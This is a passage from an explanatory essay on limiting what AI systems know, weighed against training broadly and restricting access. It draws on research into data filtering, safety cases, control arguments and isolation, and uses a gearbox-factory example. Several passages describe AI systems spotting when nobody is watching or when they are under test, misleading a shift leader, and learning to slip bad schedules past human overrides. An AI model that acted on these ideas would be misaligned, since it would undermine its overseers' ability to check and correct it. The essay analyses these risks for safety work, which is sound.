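The two positions are fairly close. Yudkowsky claims only that the reasoner would be considering general relativity, perhaps ranked below Newton's theory, while titotal takes him to mean that it would find the theory fairly likely. A summary in a later forum repost of the story makes a weaker claim, that one or two frames could reveal something like Galileo's account of falling bodies. titotal grants nearly as much, given a few more frames. Under the forum version of titotal's post, one commenter argued that general relativity might be no more complicated than Newton's theory to a mind without human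 intuitions, and someone replied that this was very hard to believe. They disagreed about which theory the reasoner should favour before it has evidence to distinguish them.

Humanity in the story also gets far more than a few frames. People escape only after the senders start talking to them and let them onto the internet, where they read about the senders' experiments. A sealed system would face the obstacle Luuk describes. It could form many hypotheses about the outside world, but it could not test them without an instrument or access to somebody else's results.

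titotal doubts that anyone will find the limits of a two-picture AI very reassuring, since a real system would have far more data. The factory's logs are also a product of human activity. If the machines stop every seventh day, a strong reasoner could infer that something outside the plant follows a weekly rhythm. It could not infer a shift leader's secrets from furnace temperatures that would be the same whatever those secrets were. This follows from Yudkowsky's own account, in which a bit conveys nothing about a quantity with which it has no correlation. Leaving out general facts about people therefore gives weaker protection against a powerful reasoner than leaving out particular ones, such as names, passwords or the layout of a power grid.

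### The competitive cost of limits

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "stunting" to mean deliberately limiting a system's faculties or information. He objects that a limited system is less useful, and that someone else can still build the unlimited one. Slight limits may leave a system dangerous, and severe ones may reduce it to ordinary software.

Gillen and Barnett give a more detailed reason to expect such limits to make a system less useful. Hard tasks require new knowledge, some of which nobody has when training ends. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, for instance, had to invent Monte Carlo methods, which use random numbers to do difficult calculations. Under Drexler's metering, people decide what the system learns next. To decide well, they would need to understand both the problem and the gaps in the system's knowledge, which would slow the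 research to near human speed. If they simply approved whatever the system asked to learn, it would in effect direct its own learning, although they could still refuse anything obviously harmful.

Gillen and Barnett also examine an AI research assistant that works in short bursts, an idea similar to Drexler's resets. It does four hours' worth of human work almost instantly, then waits for its next task. A researcher who works 12 hours a day and wants 30 times the usual output needs 360 hours of work from it, or 90 tasks, and so has eight minutes to understand each result and set the next task. If the developers erase the assistant's memory after each task, it spends its four hours catching up, as a scientist who joined the Manhattan Project for an afternoon would have. If they let it remember, it can develop skills and plans over far longer than four hours, so the limit no longer holds.

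Drexler's catalogue of technical results is only a partial answer, because it suits a finished circuit design or theorem better than a half-finished proof. Gillen and Barnett give the example of a proof that would take a person 12 hours. After the first four hours, the researcher may not be able to tell whether the assistant is making progress.

Supporters of restricted training can also reply that buyers compare systems by how well they do the job at hand. The owner of the gearbox factory gains nothing from a scheduler's knowledge of contract law unless it improves the scheduling. If restrictions reduce performance little or not at all, even a selfish developer would have no reason to reject them. How much they reduce it in practice is an empirical question.

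The reply is weaker for a larger job, such as producing a faster computer chip. A restricted system might improve one part of the circuit layout. To do more, it would need to know how existing chip factories work, which tools are available and what customers want. An unrestricted system with enough ability could also design a new factory, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits. A company that could give an AI system the whole project would have an advantage over one that could give it only the layout.

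Bostrom's objection is therefore strongest against developers who hope to match unrestricted systems at everything. It gives the gearbox factory little reason to change its scheduler, because a rival's general model would exist whether or not the factory used a narrow one. But a safe scheduler would not make that general model safer.

### Stopping other developers

Gillen and Barnett argue that any approach to AI safety must deal with less careful developers, who could build a dangerous system and release it by accident. They know of no way to do this without a powerful AI system that reliably does what people intend, such as a defence system that finds dangerous AI systems and shuts them down, though they say they would welcome being wrong.

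A system that knows nothing about people seems particularly unsuited to finding and shutting down dangerous AI systems. To find them, it would have to know about companies, data centres and networks, and to shut them down it might have to deal with people who wanted to keep them running. Critics of STEM AI have objected on AI safety forums that somebody else might build an unrestricted system the following year, and that nobody has given a plausible plan for using a system ignorant of humans to solve this problem.

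Supporters can answer that people could use the system's technical results to gain time, so the system itself would not have to stop anyone. A restricted theorem prover might, for example, help engineers check the software that protects a data centre, making it harder for thieves to steal a dangerous model. Researchers could also test alignment methods on a capable system that knows little about the outside world, where a failure should do less damage than in an unrestricted system.

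It is uncertain how much time this would gain. Gillen and Barnett expect alignment research to need new mathematics, large experiments and extensive software engineering. A restricted system might help most with the mathematics, but sceptics doubt that any proposed solution lacks only a proof. Hubinger warned that better technology could also help less careful developers.

Another reply is to leave the job of stopping others to governments. Aguirre argues for preventing the development of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence and building other kinds of AI instead. If governments could enforce such a ban, restricted systems would only have to be safe and useful, and their makers would not have to compete with unrestricted ones. Gillen and Barnett similarly want developers to stop trying to build powerful AI with training methods that adjust a model only according to its behaviour.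 They do not expect developers to listen, and they think a good outcome might require impressive levels of global coordination.

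## The case for training broadly and limiting access instead

Many developers let a model learn as widely as it can, then limit what it may read, which tools it may use and what it may change. Companies use most general models this way today. This approach avoids the question of whether a system can be useful if its knowledge is restricted.

At the gearbox factory, the owners would buy a general model and run it on a sealed computer. The software around the model would let it read the sensor logs and the order book, but not the personnel files. The model could send the machines commands within speed and temperature ranges the engineers had set, but could not change those ranges. The owners would rely on the model having no way to use whatever else it knew.

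*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives several reasons why developers may prefer to train broadly. Some tasks, such as designing a good railway system, offer too few examples for a model to learn from directly, so it may need broad pretraining before fine-tuning. A specialised system may also adapt badly when its work changes, and a factory would rather not buy new robots each time it redesigns its production line.

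### Options and incentives

Carlsmith is mainly concerned with capable systems that make plans and have strategic awareness, meaning they model the world well enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power over people. A scheduler trained only on furnace logs would lack this awareness, but a model trained on much of the internet may have it.

He says that to use such a system safely, developers have to ensure that it does not seek power in unintended ways on some set of inputs, X, and that it receives only inputs from X. The more situations X covers, the less they depend on keeping other inputs out. If the engineers have tested the factory's model only on sensor readings and orders, they should not let it read a stranger's e-mail that contains a network password.

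Developers can also control a system's circumstances, and here Carlsmith distinguishes options from incentives. Controlling options means limiting what the system could do even if it tried. His examples are a computer without internet access, which may prevent certain kinds of hacking, and a factory robot that cannot reach the outside world. Controlling incentives means making the remaining harmful options not worth taking, given the system's goals. A system that could lie might refrain if it knew that people would catch it and that this would leave it worse off. It might also earn more reward by cooperating.

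People already manage one another this way. Carlsmith imagines hiring a contractor, Bob, who wants money for himself. His employer pays him for the work and gives him no access to the company's bank account, while the law and social pressure discourage him from stealing. The arrangement works even though Bob does not share his employer's aims, but it depends on Bob's abilities. If he were a better hacker, he might get into the account unnoticed, and if he were better at avoiding detection, the threat of punishment would deter him less.

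Carlsmith therefore warns that security, monitoring and enforcement must improve as the most advanced systems become more capable. People might use other AI systems to help with this work, including ones that lack strategic awareness.

Incentives work poorly with restricted training, because a system can respond to the risk of getting caught only if it knows that somebody is watching and what the consequences would be. The scheduler trained on furnace logs knows neither, so its owners would have to control its options. The threat of punishment might deter a general model, but that model could also work out when nobody was watching. Testing has a similar weakness. Carlsmith notes that safe behaviour is easier to ensure in conditions similar to those in which it has been tested. But a system has more influence in use than under test, and a sufficiently sophisticated one might recognise the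 difference.

### Claims that an inspector can check

If the factory's owners say that their model cannot reach anything outside the plant, an inspector will want proof. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers provide that proof in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to AI. A safety case contains claims, which are statements that are either true or false; evidence, such as test results; and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims.

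A claim about the gearbox factory could concern what its system is able to do, what it has access to or what it knows:

| Limit | Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The system cannot break into a supplier's computer, even with open internet access | It fails at practice break-ins on copies of the suppliers' pages, even after engineers fine-tune it on human demonstrations |
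| Access | The system's outputs reach only the machine controllers and a screen that shows the shift leader messages from a fixed list | Network drawings, an inspection of every cable and radio, and failed attempts by hired testers to send a signal out from the system's computer |
| Knowledge | The system knows nothing about any individual employee | Records of every data source since the weights were random, searches of those data for names, and tests of the trained network that find no trace of staff |

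The capability claim, that the system is unable to cause harm, is the most demanding because it has to hold wherever the system runs. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) call this an inability argument in *Safety Cases*. Testers list the ways in which the system or its users could cause harm, then set it practice tasks that it could complete if it were capable of any of them. The developers must also show that fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has, and that it will stay incapable as it learns or as people modify it. A general model that writes good code might succeed at practice tasks that involve breaking into computer systems, and its developers then could not make the claim.

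For a system trained from scratch, the data records would strongly support the claim about what it knows. A firm that bought a general model would probably have no such records. It could ask the model about the firm's employees, but a wrong answer might only mean that the testers had asked badly.

The access claim suits a general model better. Lee and colleagues explain that traditional safety cases work because engineers design an aircraft to a precise specification and understand how its parts behave. Developers discover much of what an AI model can do only after training it. But engineers still design the cables, permissions and machine controllers around the model to a precise specification, so an inspector can examine them as they would the parts of an aircraft.

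Lee and colleagues also warn that an outside supplier may update a model without telling the firm that uses it. An update could invalidate the factory's capability tests. It would not change the cables, although a version that was better at hacking might find a way out that the previous one had missed.

### Isolation and stronger systems

Clymer and colleagues treat isolation as an example of a control argument, which is an argument that a system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome given the measures around it. Testers assume that some of the systems and users will pursue their best available strategy for causing a catastrophe. They then try to find those strategies and show that the measures defeat them.

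They have to assume the worst because ordinary operation reveals little about rare failures. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 per cent as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over the whole period of use. For a system that makes 1,000 decisions a day for a year, the average chance per decision would have to stay below about one in 365 million, which nobody could establish by watching a few months of normal operation.

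Clymer and colleagues rate safety arguments on three scales: practicality (whether developers could make the argument soon), maximum strength (how much confidence it could give) and scalability (how far it applies to very powerful systems). Isolation looks practical, since disconnecting a system from the network requires no research. It can also give great confidence when the system is fairly weak and its tasks are simple. If the factory's model has no network link and can display only 50 fixed messages, an inspector can check nearly every route out.

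This confidence declines with a stronger system. Testers can rule out only the routes they think of, and the system may find others. Its useful output is also harder to check. A shift leader can understand a message that a cutter is worn, but probably could not tell whether a completely new furnace design contained a dangerous flaw. The owners could refuse to let such designs out, but that would remove much of the reason for having a stronger system.

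None of the 16 example arguments in the paper gets full marks on all three scales, and isolation is not among the three that rank highest overall. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on inability and then on control. As systems grow more powerful, developers would have to argue that a system will behave well even though it could do great harm. Eventually, they might need AI advisers to judge whether other systems are safe. On this view, limits on access are most useful for systems strong enough to be dangerous but too weak to get around the limits.

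### Limits on learning machines in European law

European law already requires some limits of this kind. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. If a machine has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and operates with varying levels of autonomy, its control system must not cause it to act "beyond its defined task and movement space". People must also be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. *Mähroboter*, a guide to the rules for robot lawnmowers in the Austrian newspaper Heute, gives the example that a mower that learns as it works must not start mowing the pavement as well.

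The regulation also limits what learning may change. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in a risk assessment, which must also cover foreseeable hazards from the way the machine is meant to evolve. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during the learning phase. For example, the factory's system could learn to finish a gear faster, but not to unlock a guard door while the spindle was still turning.

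These rules would apply equally to a scheduler trained on furnace logs and a general model doing the same job. A fence or limit switch can enforce a movement space, but a task is harder to define. When the purchasing department connects the system to suppliers' ordering pages, somebody has to decide whether buying steel is part of its task. The regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving behaviour" either, so it is unclear whether the phrase covers a system whose weights stay fixed after training.

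Learning systems that perform safety functions, such as stopping a machine when a person comes near, also need an independent assessment. A system that only schedules batches would probably not need one. Several industry associations asked to postpone the requirement until at least 24 months after the official guidance is complete, and the European Trade Union Confederation opposed the delay.

Parts of the law are still changing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, exempts machinery from most of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. In return, the European Commission must add comparable requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. The French workplace-safety body Eurogip says that, in principle, manufacturers will not need a separate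 assessment under the AI Act.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that this leaves workers' safeguards unsettled for two years. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift truck whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record that could show the driver why. The Machinery Regulation does require safety software to record data about its decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. But the data may be used only to show a national authority that the machine complies, so they might not help the driver.

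### A knowledgeable system behind the barrier

Supporters of restricted training object that limiting access still leaves a knowledgeable system behind the barrier. If the factory's barrier fails, the log-trained scheduler can sequence furnaces but has no information about suppliers, whereas a general model could write code and convincing emails. The general model's knowledge of people also makes a failure more likely, because it helps the model mislead the shift leader.

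One objection to relying on access limits is that they mainly reduce the chance that the barrier fails. Expected harm is roughly that chance multiplied by the harm that would follow, and restricted training could reduce both. Carlsmith gives this objection some support. A system skilled at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion or military strategy, seems to him much less dangerous than a general one and about as useful for curing cancer.

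Defenders of access limits can reply that a narrow system needs a barrier too. Carlsmith points out that even specialised systems can be very dangerous, since one skilled in science could design a new virus. The factory's scheduler could ruin a furnace even if it had learned no contract law. Because the owners need a barrier either way, they would do well to design it for a system that has learned more than they think. If they wrongly believed the scheduler had learned nothing about people, they might let it send the shift leader messages without restriction.

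Broad knowledge can also prevent some accidents. The imaginary fusion-reactor builder modelled only its own warehouse, so it did not account for the radiation outside. A general model would predict that radiation injures people, and it could warn the engineers if it was honest with them.

The reply is more convincing for the gearbox factory than for a company that builds ever more capable models. The factory's owners can test their barrier against one model and keep that model for years, because scheduling gearboxes does not become much harder. Carlsmith expects strong incentives to make the most advanced systems more capable, so their developers would have to show that the barrier holds for each new model.

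## How much a system learns about what was left out of its training

Anyone who relies on a system's ignorance needs to know what it learned during training. Recent experiments suggest that developers can make a model much worse at a chosen subject, sometimes no better than guessing, but rarely keep out all knowledge of it. Outside knowledge gets in through material that a filter misses, traces in the permitted data, a general model used as the starting point, and the choices of the people who build the simulator.

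### What a filter misses

Suppose a developer has 1 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), and 0.1 per cent of them concern a subject that the developer wants to withhold. If a filter catches 99 per cent of those, the number left in the training data is

1,000,000,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10,000,000

That is only about one token in 100,000, but it is roughly 75 books of 100,000 words each, enough for a person to learn a good deal about explosives.

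The text a filter misses is probably not a random sample of what it was meant to remove. A classifier tends to miss text that looks like something else, such as a chemist's memoir with two pages on how to make a nerve agent. Running the same filter again would not help, because it would pass the same pages. The same filter would leave 100 million tokens of unwanted text in a training set ten times as large.

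Developers can catch more hazardous text by flagging text more readily, but they also lose more harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites the hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance*, which caught 98 per cent of the hazardous text, but only 44 per cent of what it flagged was hazardous. Using it meant discarding more than 8 per cent of the training data.

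Models can learn from a few incidental examples. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) note that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, picked up some basic French from English training documents, a few of which happened to contain French phrases.

### Testing filtered models

Researchers at Anthropic tried to filter information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of training data (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). They compared six kinds of classifier on harmful and harmless documents written by a language model, because they had no labelled ones. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, following written instructions, did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and 1 is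 perfect.) Sonnet was too expensive to run over a whole training set, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model that scored 0.94.

Chen and colleagues then trained pairs of models from scratch, at a size they call medium. One model in each pair learned from unfiltered data and the other from filtered data, topped up from a larger pool so that both saw the same number of examples. On multiple-choice questions about weapons-related knowledge, where guessing scores 25 per cent, the unfiltered model scored 33.7 per cent and the filtered one 30.8. Filtering cut the margin over guessing by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Performance on tests of general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly.

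The filtered model kept two thirds of the unfiltered model's margin over random guessing. Some of what remained may come from documents the filter missed, and some from ordinary chemistry and biology, which the researchers wanted to keep. The unfiltered model scored so close to chance that the test could not have shown a large effect from filtering.

Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier can score well on artificial documents and still filter poorly. When they added the instructed classifier as a second step, the filter stopped working, and the score on weapons questions rose slightly. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones, which a language model had written for the comparison.

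Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. An article on growing vegetables indoors may contain one phrase about salmonella, and a filter that judges whole documents has to keep the phrase or discard the article. They judged each token in context, so "virus" could count as medical in one sentence and as computing in another. Because small models are too weak for tests of weapons knowledge, they used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. One version of the filter left the medical tokens in the text without training the model to predict them, and the other replaced them with a blank marker.

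The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. With the blank marker, the largest one predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology and had no noticeable effect on subjects less related to medicine.

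Models improve slowly as computing power grows, so a factor of 7,000 does not mean the filtered model knew almost nothing about medicine. Rathi and Radford increased the training data in step with model size, so computing power rose roughly with the square of the size. The square root of 7,000 is about 84, so the filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, was about as good at medical text as an ordinary model with 1/84 as many, or about 21 million. Rathi and Radford trained no model that small, so the exact factor is somewhat uncertain.

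The filtered models could still recognise medicine as a subject without having learned much about it. A simple classifier that read their internal activity could separate medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as it could in an unfiltered model, but it was worse at separating neurology from infectious disease.

The results also depended heavily on the quality of the labels. Even the best token classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11 per cent of tokens. When Rathi and Radford flipped labels at random, small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively and training a larger model, which can learn the harmless material that was removed from the data that remains.

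In these experiments, filtering became more effective as the models grew. Some people on AI safety forums have suggested that it will instead matter less as models improve, because a capable model can infer what was left out. The largest model tested had only 1.8 billion parameters, and Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

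Filtering also seems to prevent complex harmful behaviours, such as helping to develop a weapon, more effectively than simple ones, such as producing offensive text, according to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). A likely reason is that developing a weapon requires many specialised facts, whereas an insult needs only ordinary words. If so, developers would find it easier to keep a system from learning how to make a nerve agent than from learning how to flatter someone. The update adds that developers can hardly be sure they have removed every harmful example from such large datasets.

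### Storing knowledge where developers can delete it

Shilov and colleagues assume that the classifier will miss some unwanted text, and try to control where in the network the missed material ends up. They reserve a small group of weights for the unwanted subject. Text that the classifier confidently labels as being about that subject changes only those weights. For some of the text it labels harmless, they switch the reserved weights off so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. The remaining text, including whatever the classifier missed, trains the whole network. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

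The method also works on text that nobody labelled because, once the reserved weights have begun to handle the subject, further passages on it mostly change those same weights. Shilov and colleagues checked this by measuring how strongly different kinds of text changed each part of the network.

In their first test, they trained a model with 64 million parameters on simple children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They reserved about 3 per cent of the units in each layer and left a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. In effect, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. The leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2 per cent with up to 40 per cent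 of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models.

At that rate, the 10 million missed tokens in the filter example would count for only 50,000 to 200,000, or at most about a book and a half. But nobody knows whether the rate would hold in a model thousands of times larger, or for a subject that is harder to tell apart from related subjects than Spanish is from English.

Their second test is closer to a real case. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology by deleting weights. For comparison, they trained other models on filtered data. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, and a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general knowledge, the model with deleted weights was worse at biology than either filtered model. It kept some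 of the chemistry and medicine that the strict filter removed, but learned less biology from those articles than the weakly filtered model did. The method needed about 5 or 6 per cent more computing power than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

Shilov and colleagues call these results a proof of concept. They measured how well the models predicted text, which may not reflect how well the models could use what they had learned. The developer also has a complete model, including the unwanted knowledge, until someone deletes the reserved weights. Shilov and colleagues regard this as an advantage because trusted users, such as biosecurity researchers, could have the complete version. Supporters of restricted training might see it as another model to keep secure.

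Many large models now use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the method to this design and applies it to a model that already has the hazardous knowledge. New experts receive the hazardous text, and the router cannot send general text to them. The original experts train only on general text, so their hazardous knowledge is supposed to decay. The developer can then remove the new experts.

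### What permitted data reveal

The gearbox factory's engineers used only the plant's data, but people and markets affected those data too. The table lists separately what a model could learn from the logs alone and what a general model could add from its existing knowledge.

| Log | From the log alone | With a general model's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Shift times | Scrap rates follow a three-week cycle, as if three groups took turns | The groups are crews of people, who tire at night |
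| Order volumes | Most customers' orders fall in the same months | The industry is in a slump, and the dates may match a known recession |
| Power use | The lights come on earlier for part of the year, and the machines stop on certain dates | The length of the day gives the latitude, and the public holidays suggest the country |

A system can come to represent people without any data about them. Suppose each shift makes 400 gearboxes, and one crew scraps 2 per cent of them while another scraps 3 per cent. A single shift produces about 8 or about 12 scrapped gearboxes, but chance alone moves either number by about 3, so one shift is weak evidence of who was working. Over ten shifts each, the totals are about 80 and 120, and chance moves them by only about 10. A system that learns to predict scrap may therefore learn about the crews, just as it learned about the furnace door, though it would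 have no word for them and would know nothing about their lives outside this work.

The power log contains information that such a system doesn't need. If the lights are off for about 16½ hours a day in June and just under 8 in December, the plant lies at about 51 degrees north. But a model needs only the seasonal curve to predict the electricity bill. *That Alien Message* describes reasoners who extract everything their data allow, whereas a model in ordinary training learns what reduces its error on the task, which may be much less.

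A general model could work out the latitude because it already knows about the Earth. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested inferences of this kind on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models since replaced by much stronger ones. The researchers worried that developers might delete every statement of a dangerous fact and still leave enough hints for a model to reconstruct it.

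Researchers gave Paris the name "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on its distances from known cities, such as 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. One distance places the unknown city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A second usually narrows it to the two points where the circles cross, and a third picks out one of them. No single training example identified the city, and none of the known cities was within 2,000 kilometres of it. The full training set had 25,225 examples, split equally among five unknown cities.

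The researchers then asked about City 50337 in ordinary language, without showing the model the distances again. It could name the city and the country and say what people eat there more often than chance would explain. In other tasks, models learned how biased a coin was from individual tosses, and wrote out the definition of a mathematical function after seeing only pairs of inputs and outputs. They did this without writing down any reasoning that a person could have checked. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task both were tested on, but performance was unreliable, and GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the functions.

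The result is less worrying for a system trained from scratch, because GPT-3.5's training had already covered Paris and the model only had to infer that City 50337 was another name for it. The experiment does not show that a model can reconstruct a subject its training never described. Rathi and Radford's models were trained on plenty of biology and still scored close to chance on medical exams.

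Later work has found similar inferences. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that language models can use facts from earlier training to interpret later examples. It also summarises studies in which models could describe behaviour they had learned only from examples, and in which they learned more from sources that had proved reliable. If the order of training matters in this way, an inspector cannot judge each batch of data separately. For example, a harmless list of supplier codes in the first batch might explain a pattern of late deliveries in the fifth.

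### What the builders bring with them

A general model already has the knowledge in the right-hand column of the table. If the factory's engineers fine-tune one on their logs, it only has to connect a three-week cycle in the scrap rate with what it learned about shift work in pretraining.

A system that starts from random weights can still learn about people from its simulator. The factory's simulator has so far contained no employees. Suppose its builders add a shift leader who overrides 30 per cent of the schedules that leave a furnace idle for more than ten minutes at a time, and 5 per cent of all others. Overridden schedules earn less reward, so training with these two rates will teach the system to get a bad schedule past the shift leader by splitting a 24-minute gap into three gaps of eight minutes, even if the furnace wastes just as much heat.

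The builders might have added the shift leader for good reasons, since schedules that staff reject are useless. They might not think of those two numbers as data about people, and searching the training data for names would not find them. The same is true of a calendar of working days, an order generator that imitates past sales, or a scoring rule that makes some customers' deliveries more urgent than others.

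### Models trained only on old texts

Some of the best evidence about leaks comes from language models trained only on texts from before a certain year. Researchers mostly build these models to study history or to test forecasts without hindsight, but the models are also useful for testing restricted training. A text from 1910 cannot report the events of 1936, so if a model meant to be trained only on texts up to 1910 can describe those events, its training data almost certainly included later text.

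In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They filtered the texts with a classifier for anachronistic phrases. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version had nevertheless learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president of the United States in 1936, and could list New Deal laws. The larger version had also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

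Such leaks can come from misdated documents, or from old books with introductions or footnotes added later. They can also come from developers' tools. Levine and colleagues found that modern AI systems for transcribing scanned pages sometimes insert made-up modern facts into the old text. They also used a Claude model to judge talkie's answers during later training, after which the 7-billion-parameter version wrote its answers in numbered lists like those in web articles, an effect that doesn't require any modern documents in the pretraining data.

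Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to close more of these routes. Their model has 7.24 billion parameters and learned from 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' credits. They also built their own tokenizer, the list of word pieces into which a model divides text, because a list drawn from modern text would have included modern words. When they taught the model to follow instructions, each example answer could use only words from the historical passage it was based on, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

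To check the result, they measured how much 2,344 historical events surprised the model. For a description of n bytes (a byte is roughly one letter) to which the model assigns probability p, surprise is

−log₂(p) ÷ n

A higher number means the model gave the description a lower probability. The numbers were higher for events after 1913 than for earlier ones, while a modern model's numbers changed comparatively little across the centuries. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the cutoff works, though they say removing every leak remains difficult.

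But average surprise can hide individual leaks. Talkie also showed higher surprise at events after 1930 than at earlier ones, but it had still learned about the division of Germany. For a safety claim, one leaked fact, such as a password, may matter more than the average.

In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) measured how much models learned about a period left out of their training. He collected about 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918 and trained models with 47, 107 and 349 million parameters on them. The largest model's loss was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on vocabulary from after 1918 than on vocabulary from the period, which means it assigned each byte of the later vocabulary a probability nearly nine times lower on average. Two modern Polish models showed no such gap.

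Dates in library catalogues were not enough to keep later text out. Kocur found 13 scans from collections that hold modern editions, and the date field had flagged none of them. Searching for modern words and years also wrongly flagged older texts as modern. "Stalin" was a surname in the press of 1914, a loan agreement from 1908 mentioned 1968 because repayments ran until then, and scanning software had misread 1289 in an old encyclopedia as 1989. Later translations were missed because the library classified books by the period of the original work. Eleven volumes of Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s ended up in the training data.

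Kocur estimated that, after the filtering, between 0.04 and 0.38 per cent of the corpus was later text from the collection of transcribed literature. The lower figure covers text that is certainly later, and the upper one includes every work that might be. In a corpus of 6.7 billion tokens, that is about 2.7 million to 26 million, a range that includes the 10 million of the filter example. Kocur's documents had publication dates, but a developer who wants to withhold "knowledge of how to manipulate people" has no such date to check.

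*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) states the condition for a clean cutoff formally. If τ is the cutoff date, every text σ in the pretraining data and every text σ in the later instruction data must satisfy

date(σ) ≤ τ

The condition has to hold at both stages, because a single modern set of instructions can bring back what the pretraining data left out. The gearbox factory would likewise need a rule that every log, simulator setting and piece of feedback must come from inside the domain, and the engineers would still have to decide where the domain ends.

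### Penalising knowledge of the outside

Patrick LaVictoire, developing an idea from a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, proposed acting on what the network represents instead of on its data. While the system learns its job, a second network, called an adversary, tries to read facts about the outside world from the system's internal activity. Training then penalises the system whenever the adversary does too well. One can write the proposal as a loss function, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

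L(θ) = T(θ) + λ · max(0, B − A(θ))

θ is the system's weights, and L(θ) is the total loss. T(θ) is the system's error at its job, such as scheduling furnaces. A(θ) is the adversary's error when it guesses outside facts from the system's internal activity. B is the error on the same facts of a baseline model that developers already consider safe. The positive number λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the job error. The term max(0, B − A(θ)) equals B − A(θ) when that difference is positive and zero otherwise.

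The adversary's error comes from a calculation of its own:

A(θ) = the minimum over φ of the average of ℓ(g(h(x; θ); φ), y)

In this formula, x is an input to the system, such as an hour of sensor readings, and h(x; θ) is the system's resulting internal activity. The adversary g, with weights φ, uses that activity to predict an outside fact y, and ℓ measures how wrong the prediction is. The average runs over many pairs of inputs and facts. In practice, the two networks train together. The adversary adjusts φ to improve its predictions, while the system adjusts θ partly to make those predictions worse.

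Suppose y is whether the shift leader will override a schedule. The baseline predicts this with an average error of 0.8, the adversary gets its error down to 0.5, and λ is 2. The penalty is then 2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.6, and training will push the system to represent less about the shift leader. If the adversary's error rises to 0.85, the penalty is zero. The system can therefore contain as much information about the outside as the baseline does without being penalized. LaVictoire included this allowance so that the penalty would not destroy the system's ability to do its job. One of his examples is a system that plays text-based adventure games without understanding human psychology any better than a simple language model.

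Critics replied that the penalty covers only the outside facts that the engineers choose as y. If they choose overrides, the system can still learn when the purchasing department is short of staff, and training will favour any outside knowledge that improves the schedule without helping that particular adversary. A low penalty also shows only that this adversary found nothing, and a stronger one might still succeed.

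Another suggestion was to reverse the list, so that the penalty would cover everything the system represents except knowledge of its domain. Engineers would no longer have to think of every outside fact, but they would have to define the domain through examples, which might make it too wide or too narrow. The factory's repair notes would cause trouble again, because if the engineers leave them out of the domain, the penalty may erase what the system needs to know about a failing spindle.

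## Whether aims and behaviour stay inside the training domain

Keeping facts about people out of a system limits the plans it can form, but does not determine what the system will try to achieve or how it will behave in situations its training didn't cover. A scheduler trained from random weights gets any aims it has from its training in the factory or simulator. A general model already has habits before engineers fine-tune it on gearbox logs, and that narrow training can change how it behaves in situations unrelated to the factory.

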